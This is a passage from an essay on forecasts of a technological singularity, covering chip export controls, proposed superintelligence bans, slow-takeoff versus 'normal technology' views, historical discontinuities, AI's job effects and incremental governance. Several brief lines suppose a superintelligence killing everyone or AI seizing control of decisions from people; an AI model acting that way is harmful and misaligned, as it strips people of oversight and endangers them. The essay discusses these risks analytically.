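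Mollick attributes much of the steady improvement in chips to Japanese competition. At first, if the few American companies able to make a new memory chip ran into trouble, the whole generation came out late. Then the Japanese government put a quarter of a billion dollars into a joint research programme, and Japanese companies brought out the 64-kilobit memory chip almost two years before most of their American rivals. After that, a company that fell behind the usual pace lost its market. This pressure would have kept chips improving even if nobody had heard of Moore's law, so the history supports Vinge's point about competition at least as well as it supports Fisher and Severini's point about belief.

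Belief and competition could not sustain the pace of Moore's law indefinitely. By 2016 Intel had delayed its next generation of transistors and the industry was scrapping its roadmap for Moore's law, as MIT Technology Review reported. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), published in *Nature* that February, announced the end of the industry's pursuit of the law. Companies had known the target and wanted to meet it, but each step had become harder and more expensive. A forecast can help bring about only what is physically possible and affordable. If ideas for improving AI run out quickly, there won't be an intelligence explosion, even if everyone believes in one.

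### Forecasts that prevent their outcome

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Later measurements supported their warning, chemical companies found substitutes, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, in a treaty that every country eventually joined. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, so the worst consequences of unchecked use will probably never happen. The warning worked because it reached people who had a reason to act and an affordable way to do so.

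Something similar may have happened with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Governments responded with inspections, promises to defend allies and a treaty against the weapons' spread. Today nine countries have them.

But a forecaster can't count every warning that didn't come true as a success. Von Foerster urged people to have smaller families and they did, but birth rates fell mainly because of contraception, schooling and rising incomes, and there is little sign that his formula contributed. The ozone warning has a stronger claim because governments cited it and then cut production of the gases named in it.

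Forecasts of superhuman AI have led some people to build it and others to try to prevent it. Fear of it moved Altman and Musk to found OpenAI as a competitor to Google, and moved others to propose bans. Which response prevails depends on whether people who believe the forecast think they can stop superhuman AI from being built. The claim that it is inevitable therefore matters a good deal, because people who accept that claim will think they cannot stop it.

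### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks the trouble starts earlier, with the way people talk about possible technologies. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a kind of sentence that opens with a possibility and ends with a demand. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version drops the "if" and treats a remote possibility as though it created obligations now, so that anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing soon is already complicit in murder.

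Arguments about a singularity often treat a possibility as settled. "If someone builds a superhuman machine, its owner will dominate the world" is a conditional that people can debate, but "We have to build it before our rivals do" assumes that someone will build the machine. A detailed plan for the rights of uploaded minds similarly assumes that such minds will exist. Nordmann criticises both opponents and enthusiasts of such technologies because both lend credibility to a future that nobody has examined. As *Against nanoethics* summarises the point, early ethical debate can itself give a false impression of inevitability.

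He compares this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He considers ethical concern scarce and thinks people should not squander it on incredible futures. The science fiction writer Karl Schroeder has a related worry about planning. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), he thinks the singularity has become a "default future" that everybody assumes, and compares it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German tanks went around in 1940. He proposes developing rival pictures of the future in equal detail, and one of his own is a world in which intelligence is not the main driver of change.

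Nordmann's criticism only partly fits Bostrom. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "nobody is certain" to "both outcomes are equally probable", and compares it to creationists' demands for equal treatment. This reading has some basis, since Bostrom did say that ruling AI out was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. But he concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which doesn't require even odds, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

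*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) criticizes a forecast about brain implants. Patients with electrodes in their brains could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. The minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann called this fantastic, because spelling out letters by concentrating hard is not a first step towards transmitting thoughts. The forecast date was wrong, but in 2023 two teams decoded attempted speech from patients' brains at 62 and 78 words a minute, close to half the speed of conversation. The teams read the signals that would have moved the patients' lips and tongues, so Nordmann was right that nobody was transmitting thoughts, although the workshop was not far wrong about the speed.

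His demand that people look first at the present now supports discussing some claims about the singularity, but not others. In 2007, machines that help to design their successors were hypothetical. In 2026, companies measure how much of their research AI does, so people can consider the consequences without treating a hypothetical as fact. Uploaded minds and machines that fill the universe with intelligence are still hypothetical.

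### Technologies that people held back

Vinge's premise that competition defeats every ban is a claim about how people behave, so past cases can test it.

| Technology | What a cheat would gain | Could others detect it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying gases | Little, once substitutes existed | Yes, from air samples | Production almost ended, and in 2018 scientists detected new emissions, partly traced to eastern China, which then fell |
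| Human cloning | Little | Perhaps not at first | No confirmed birth |
| Gene-edited babies | Little for a country, some fame for a scientist | Only after the event | A Chinese scientist announced the first births in 2018 and went to prison |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Hardly | The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly expanded its programme |
| Defences against nuclear missiles | Potentially large | Yes, by satellite | A Soviet-American treaty limited them from 1972 until the US withdrew in 2002 |
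| Nuclear weapons | Large | Often, from factories and tests | Nine countries have them |

So bans don't always fail. But defenders of Vinge can reply that restraint held where cheats had little to gain or were easy to catch, and the table mostly supports this. The biological weapons ban failed where cheating was hardest to detect. The missile treaty is the best counterexample, since it held for thirty years between bitter rivals, although the defences of the time worked so badly that neither side gave up much. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is impressive but doesn't refute Vinge, because his argument requires only one builder. The history of nuclear power even supports his argument. Americans nearly stopped building reactors after the 1970s, but France came to rely on them for most of its electricity, and China is now building more than any other country.

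One reply to the claim that the singularity is inevitable is that restraint depends on whether people can detect cheating, since advanced AI promises large gains to whoever has it. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can count the chips and withhold them.

The United States is already restricting China's access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using such chips abroad without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the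 Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If so, a government can slow a determined competitor considerably. But the rule leaves American companies free to build as fast as they like, so it doesn't test whether anyone could stop the AI race.

A bill in Congress would test the claim that the singularity is inevitable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Vinge's objection applies to both, since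 an American law would not bind Chinese companies. A pause in the country with the leading labs would still slow the field for a while, and it might make an agreement easier to reach by showing that one side was willing to stop.

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement includes a commitment to stop building anything or a way for one side to check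 on the other. Vinge imagined governments in deadly fear, which would presumably have gone further, so the talks are little evidence of whether such governments could hold back.

Inspectors could count chips much more easily than they could detect a better algorithm. A treaty that capped computing power would work well if extra thinking cannot replace experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two results suggests. If it can, as their other result suggests, a country could obey the cap and keep competing by improving its algorithms, which its rivals would find much harder to detect.

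## Gradual change as a rival forecast

Most people who doubt that a singularity is coming still expect technology to change the world, but gradually. People use "gradual" for at least three conflicting forecasts, though it sounds like a single cautious default. Slow takeoff is a claim about the growth of the world economy, and it ends in a transformation as large as a singularity. The gentle singularity is a claim about how such a transformation will feel to the people living through it. People who see AI as a normal technology expect the transformation itself to take decades, because firms and institutions change slowly however capable the machines are.

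### Slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has since applied this test to the past.

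Even the slow version, in which the economy doubles in four years, requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent pace. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works through an example in which AI can replace people completely and AI's output triples every year. The table uses that example and also assumes that human output grows by 3% a year and that AI starts at about 1% of the economy.

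| Year | World output | Growth over the year before | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 1% |
| 1 | 106 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 117 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 145 | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | 222 | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 447 | 102% | 74% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff. The first year would look like an ordinary boom. Astral Codex Ten, discussing a model by Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all human work, by economic value, to all of it, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

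Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one, so it comes first, and that its effect is almost as large. The world would therefore be changing fast well before anyone built the most powerful systems. He thought this pattern had usually held in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The human brain may be the best counterexample to gradual change. Chimpanzees have brains rather like ours but no science, so an AI slightly short of some threshold might be nearly useless, and an AI slightly past it might transform everything. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will select AI for usefulness at every stage. His reply is convincing for abilities that engineers can measure, but less so for research judgement,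 which they struggle to measure and therefore to train.

Yudkowsky rejects the economic measure. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, so the dramatic growth figures would never appear. Someone can also accept Christiano's view of the technology and still doubt that its effects will show up first in economic statistics. AI might take control of important decisions from people while it is still a small part of the economy.

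AI Impacts checked the definition against estimates of past world output by looking at whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. The group found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC. Since estimates for that period are mostly guesses about population, the exceptions are weak evidence that fast takeoffs have happened. But the check could have found many exceptions or none, so Christiano's forecast does not presuppose the shape of the future.

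### The gentle singularity

In his essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, Altman wrote that takeoff had started but that the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". According to TechRadar, he thought the singularity would happen "bit by bit", and that people looking back in a few decades would see that the gradual changes had added up to something big.

He argued from geometry that exponential progress always looks steep ahead and flat behind. But an exponential looks the same from every point, whether it describes a savings account that pays 2% interest or an imagined economy that doubles every month, so its shape can't show that change will be gentle. That depends more on how the doubling time compares with the time people need to adjust. Over a forty-year career, a worker would live through two doublings if each took twenty years, and forty if each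 took one.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz criticized the essay as an attempt to convince people that everything would be fine, when he thought that by default it would not be. "Gentle" can mean that change comes in small steps or that it does little harm, and the two are easily confused. Each year's carbon dioxide emissions, for example, add only a little to global warming, but the total can still be dangerous.

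Altman's forecast is about how people experience the change, so evidence about the speed of AI research has little bearing on it. If most people found their work or daily routine overturned within a few weeks, as many did when the pandemic closed schools and offices in March 2020, that would count against the forecast. The same amount of change spread over ten years would not, even if people hated it throughout.

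### AI as a normal technology

The forecast that differs most from a singularity comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, mostly through diffusion, the spread of an invention through firms, institutions and daily life. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

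They divide the route from an invention to its effects into four stages. The examples in the table come from software, the field where Narayanan thinks adoption is furthest along.

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models that can write code | How fast research goes, and how much researchers can learn without seeing the methods in real use |
| Products | Coding agents | The work of turning a model that often succeeds into a tool that people can rely on |
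| Early adoption | Programmers learn to supervise agents | The time people need to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Companies write software for themselves instead of buying it | Reorganising firms and changing laws, which many people have to agree on |

Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, that adaptation to AI takes decades and has not really begun, even in software. His main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric one, and gained little. They took forty years to work out that electricity could carry power to wherever a machine stood, which let them arrange the factory around the order of the work. They also had to change how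 they trained and hired people.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam brought most of its gains only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine, according to an IMF article (2025). One reason is that fast growth in a small part of the economy adds little to the total. If steam-powered industries make up 5% of an economy and their productivity grows by 10% a year, they add only half a percentage point to the growth of the whole.

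None of this would stop a laboratory from advancing quickly while everyone else caught up. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that either, because researchers improve their methods partly by learning what goes wrong when people use the products. Each round of progress therefore depends on people using the results of the previous one. The article's example is Waymo's driverless cars, whose development goes back twenty years. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) adds a recent case of an institution limiting how fast a technology spreads. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but California still barred them from freeways that month, after several had driven into a construction closure.

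*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, presents the opposite picture, in which a company's AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent mostly inside the laboratory. The *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they answered that it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They compared the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try predicting computers.

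In his keynote, Narayanan took self-improving AI more seriously than in the original essay, but denied that it would automatically lead to the rest of a singularity. He separated four achievements: AI that builds its own successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that a company could reach the first without reaching any of the others. For example, the slow part of curing a disease is testing treatments on thousands of people, which can take ten to fifteen years, and a more intelligent computer could not replace those tests.

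The example fits medicine, but delays vary greatly in length between fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no patient trials, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A better algorithm for training AI would also need no patient trials, though researchers would still need computing power to test it. External delays could therefore keep superhuman AI from curing diseases quickly but do much less to keep people from building it.

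*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay has stayed popular mainly because people, including its critic, would like it to be true. That may be so, but many people would also like a singularity to happen. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is normal. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their account of the labour market, since growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%, but finds the dangers of AI abnormal. They concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adapt. They therefore rely on separate arguments about defence.

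### How often technologies have jumped

All this rests on a general belief that technology usually improves steadily. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to check that belief. The researchers gathered suggestions of inventions that might have caused a sudden jump in progress, chose measures on which the jump ought to appear, and collected historical figures. This produced 38 trends, ranging from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

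The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a quantity that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600, and five years later a new development took it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken a hundred years, so the development came 95 years early. They called a jump large if it amounted to at least a hundred years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

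They found 39 large jumps, but most came in trends with so few or such erratic data that a jump was hard to distinguish from noise. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
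- the second cable, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, which shot shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Several famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's eye. The neural network that won the image recognition contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the trend, though only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

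Whether an event counts as a jump often depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. For a short message, that was about two thousand years ahead of the trend, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in destruction per dollar.

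How sudden an advance looks can also depend on the curve used to project past progress. The ship *Great Eastern* was about four hundred years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only eleven or thirteen years ahead of that curve. Ships did not keep growing along it. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

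The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden break. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles overtook bombers in the same way in 1957, and Grace thinks that someone who had been watching rockets improve could have predicted it. So someone who expected the technology to improve gradually and someone who expected a sudden jump in the record could both have been right.

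How the researchers chose their cases limits the study's value as evidence about AI. AI Impacts (2019) warned that they had no formal procedure and that the set was probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, because they were looking for such jumps. About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump at some point, but the share among technologies in general is probably lower. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, counting smaller and less certain ones, against 0.7 for everything else. This gives gradualists some support, because economic output combines thousands of such features, and a jump in one usually has little effect on the total.

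But the study is much weaker evidence about how fast a gradual trend can go. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which makes jumps very hard to find in a field that is already moving quickly. METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months implies a thousandfold increase in three years. A model released tomorrow with a thousand times the time horizon of today's best would be only three years ahead of that trend, and AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity. Grace also noticed that in fourteen of the fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the earlier rate.

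### Four years of adoption

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Electricity spread far more slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and only about half of American homes had electricity by 1925.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison confuses deployment with diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In 2025 they pointed out that OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available for almost a year and fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. People were slow to change their habits, as the theory predicts, but a change to the product increased use almost at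 once without requiring them to.

The clearest evidence of a gap between AI's capabilities and its effects comes from programming. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite research on 100,000 developers which found that AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. They explain that the job also includes deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, while AI has mainly sped up the building.

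Their explanation fits the numbers well. If writing code is a quarter of the work and becomes eight times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, output rises by 28%. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only a third, so a huge leap in what the models can do would make almost no further difference.

By the same arithmetic, output would rise 1.8-fold if AI made half of the work eight times as fast, 4.7-fold if it did so for nine-tenths of the work, and eightfold if it did so for all of it. Most of the gain comes when the last slow parts speed up. Bottlenecks can therefore explain why little has happened so far without implying that the rest will happen slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain responsible for decisions, so in their view the last parts will stay slow.

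Unreliability is another reason for the gap. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same tasks, so a company can safely give it those. Or it might fail at random on 30% of tasks, so somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

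Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number employed. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

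All three findings are compatible with AI having reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations without having reduced employment as a whole. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for everything that has happened to young workers since 2022. It doesn't account for the American gap between workers more and less exposed to AI, although the exposed occupations may have had other problems. For instance, many technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic.

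A lack of layoffs is weaker evidence of slow change than it looks. If a tenth of a company's staff leave every year and it stops replacing them, it will be about a fifth smaller in two years without dismissing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's effects would appear first in hiring. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that the number of US software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

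Some of the lost jobs may be due to forecasts of AI rather than to AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a survey of more than a thousand executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI's effects, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Employment figures from such companies partly reflect managers' expectations of AI, so they are poor evidence of how quickly the technology is spreading.

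Slow diffusion alone also cannot distinguish the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict it, but so would someone who expects a company to develop superintelligence in its laboratory before it affects most of the economy. If anything, slow diffusion counts most against Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff, which requires weaker AI to transform the economy first. The longer products and institutions hold back the effects of weaker AI, the more likely much stronger AI is to arrive while the world economy is still growing at 3% a year.

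### What gradualists assume

Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and they regard this as a strength. Part of the thesis is close to a tautology, since AI can hardly benefit or harm people until someone uses it. That part is equally true whether the effects take three months or fifty years. The separate claim that the effects will take decades needs evidence about how quickly people adapt.

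They also say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Their forecast is about diffusion, so they can reasonably ignore most news about capabilities, even though this could look like presupposing the shape of the future. The test is whether any data would have changed the forecast, and they would fail it only if they also dismissed fast adoption, for example by deciding that whatever had spread quickly was not really diffusion. Their distinction between deployment and diffusion makes that tempting, but they can avoid it by saying in advance which kinds of use count.

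The forecast of gradual change depends heavily on the choice of electricity as the precedent. Factories took forty years to reorganise around electric power, but most American adults had a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone. A forecaster who starts from smartphones will expect AI to spread much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that buying a smartphone is easier than rebuilding a factory, and that AI's largest effects will require something more like rebuilding.

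AI differs from electricity in two ways that could speed its adoption. It arrives through computers and networks that offices already have. It may also be able to do some of the adapting. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can itself rewrite a company's old software or train its staff. It can't make a regulator trust it or persuade two departments to merge. How much faster AI will spread than electricity depends on how much of the delay was design work and how much was getting people to agree, and the history of factories doesn't settle that for offices.

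Institutions also don't always set the pace. New companies built around AI may replace old ones instead of waiting for them to reorganise. More importantly for a singularity, an AI company can use its own models in its own research without asking a customer, a regulator or a hospital to change anything. The feedback that r measures could grow strong inside a few companies while every other institution adapted as slowly as in the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research is still far from automated. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they published in August 2026, gives early evidence for this from two case studies. The evidence agrees with METR's finding that models were weakest where the work called for judgement. Their answer is reasonable for now, but it's a claim about capabilities, and their theory wasn't supposed to depend on those.

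Narayanan comes close to admitting this in his keynote. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026 he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improvement as a possible cause. Someone who expects a singularity in 2035 could agree with that statement. With that condition, the framework describes what happens if there is no discontinuity, so it can't also be a reason to think that there won't be one. That argument can rest only on his points about clinical trials and other external delays.

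Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. When critics imagine AI owning companies and dismissing employees, Narayanan replies that such a world would already be dystopian and that laws should prevent it. He may be right about the laws. But if change stays gradual because governments decide to keep people in charge, the forecast depends on that decision, and the history of electricity can't show that governments will make it.

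Some observations would clearly count against each forecast.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | AI takes over nearly all AI research while world output is still growing at about 3% a year |
| Gentle singularity | Most people's work or daily life changes drastically within a few months |
| AI as normal technology | Software releases start to rise as fast as the amount of code, large companies let AI run whole departments, or productivity in rich countries grows by more than 5% a year for several years before 2035 |

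As tests of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test the first prediction fairly easily by entering AI systems in forecasting tournaments. If the AI systems clearly won, that would undermine the claim that people with good tools are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, although it would not show that institutions had begun to adapt faster.

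Economic statistics would be a slow way to find out, because governments usually publish growth figures months after the period they cover and then revise them. In the slow takeoff in the first table, growth is 11% in year 2, which an economist might attribute to a boom, and by year 5 output is doubling every year. A gradualist who waited for two more years of data to be sure would have about a year left to act before then.

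## Developing technology step by step under uncertainty

A person can expect a singularity and still want to develop AI in small, careful steps, or expect decades of gradual change and see no need for care. A forecast of how fast the world will change does not settle how to act when nobody is sure. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, for almost the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is abnormal, it would be dangerous for the West to slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

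Gradual change can also do lasting harm. The Canadian government closed Newfoundland's main cod fishery in 1992 after decades of heavy fishing, and it stayed closed for more than thirty years. Anyone who expects slow change to give people time to fix their mistakes is also predicting that people will notice the mistakes and be able to fix them.

### Popper's piecemeal engineering

Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. A plan for a whole society would have to allow for discoveries that nobody has made yet, so he thought such plans were bound to fail. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering" instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a government using this method pursues one specific goal at a time, looks for unintended effects and corrects them. Popper wanted governments to begin by relieving suffering that nearly everyone recognises, and to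 leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals.

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to learn what caused a result. Suppose a hospital introduces AI diagnosis, cuts its night staff and changes its drug supplier in the same month, and more patients die. Nobody can easily tell which change was responsible. If the hospital instead tries the AI on two of its ten wards and changes nothing else, it can compare the wards, and a mistake affects only a fifth of them. The hospital also has to be able to reverse the change, and it learns much less from a trial if it has already dismissed the doctors who used to make the diagnoses.

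Some changes can't be made in small steps. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967, because it could not test the new rule on only some of the cars. A treaty that caps computing power has a similar problem, since it does little until nearly every major competitor joins. Popper's method suits changes that can be divided into small steps, and those may not be the most important ones.

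### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why technology is hard to correct. When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants, and had no reason to worry about the ozone layer. When Molina and Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, refrigerators and factories around the world relied on the gases.

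Like Popper, Collingridge expected decision-makers to be wrong, so he advised them to prefer technologies whose errors are cheap to correct. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start building one large power station now, or add 100 megawatts a year in small stations. If demand stops growing after three years, a company building small stations can stop at 300 megawatts, while one building the large station has a half-finished plant that it doesn't need. The small stations may be worth building even if each megawatt costs more, because the company can stop adding them if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

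Later writers have tried to ease the dilemma both by learning about a technology's effects sooner and by keeping it easy to change for longer.

### Foresight, humility and resilience

The political scientist David Guston and his colleagues developed anticipatory governance in the 2000s, mainly for nanotechnology. Researchers work out several plausible futures, discuss them with members of the public, and place social scientists in laboratories to ask about design choices while those choices are still easy to change. Guston presents this as practice in responding to surprises and doesn't claim to predict which future will arrive. Using several futures partly answers Nordmann's complaint that early debate makes one imagined future look inevitable. It doesn't solve Collingridge's problem if nobody imagined the harm, as with damage to the ozone layer.

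In *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued against trying to control complex systems from outside. The full text, posted on his website as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, calls the singularity a "new religion" that grew out of the worship of exponential growth. Ito contrasts companies, which pursue only money, with living things, which exchange many kinds of molecules and use one another's waste as food. These exchanges help limit growth. Under the motto "Humility over Control", he wants designers to see themselves as participants in the systems they change, and to judge a system by its health and adaptability rather than its size or power. Following the systems theorist Donella Meadows, he thinks that changing a system's goals has more effect than changing its rules.

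Ito is also forecasting when he expects growth to slow and nature to adapt. His advice does not depend on that forecast, but it is hard to apply. He compares good interventions to music, which would not help someone who has to decide this week whether to release a model. His point about goals is more useful. A company that investors reward only for growth has a reason not to stop and check the results of its last step, and competition strengthens that reason.

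Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more definite policy, which they call resilience. They take the term from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". The policies fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts in government and requiring developers to be open about risky systems
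- preparing direct defences, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and authority widely, through competition, openly available models and several regulators instead of one

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens to AI. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still cautiously recommend it, provided governments are ready to change course.

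Readiness to change course is not enough for one of these policies, because publishing a model's weights can't be reversed. Anyone can keep a copy, so a government that later changes its mind can stop future releases but can't recall the published weights. Open models may still be worth the risk, and they help independent researchers find flaws.

### Safeguards with a trigger

Another approach is to choose a safeguard now and apply it only when tests show that AI has reached a stated capability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention such "if-then commitments" as an example of preparation that takes few resources. Until a test gives the agreed result, the commitment requires only designing and running the tests. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can therefore support the same rule.

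Anthropic applied a safeguard of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use to help with weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. Acting without proof was sensible, because waiting for it would have defeated much of the purpose of having a trigger.

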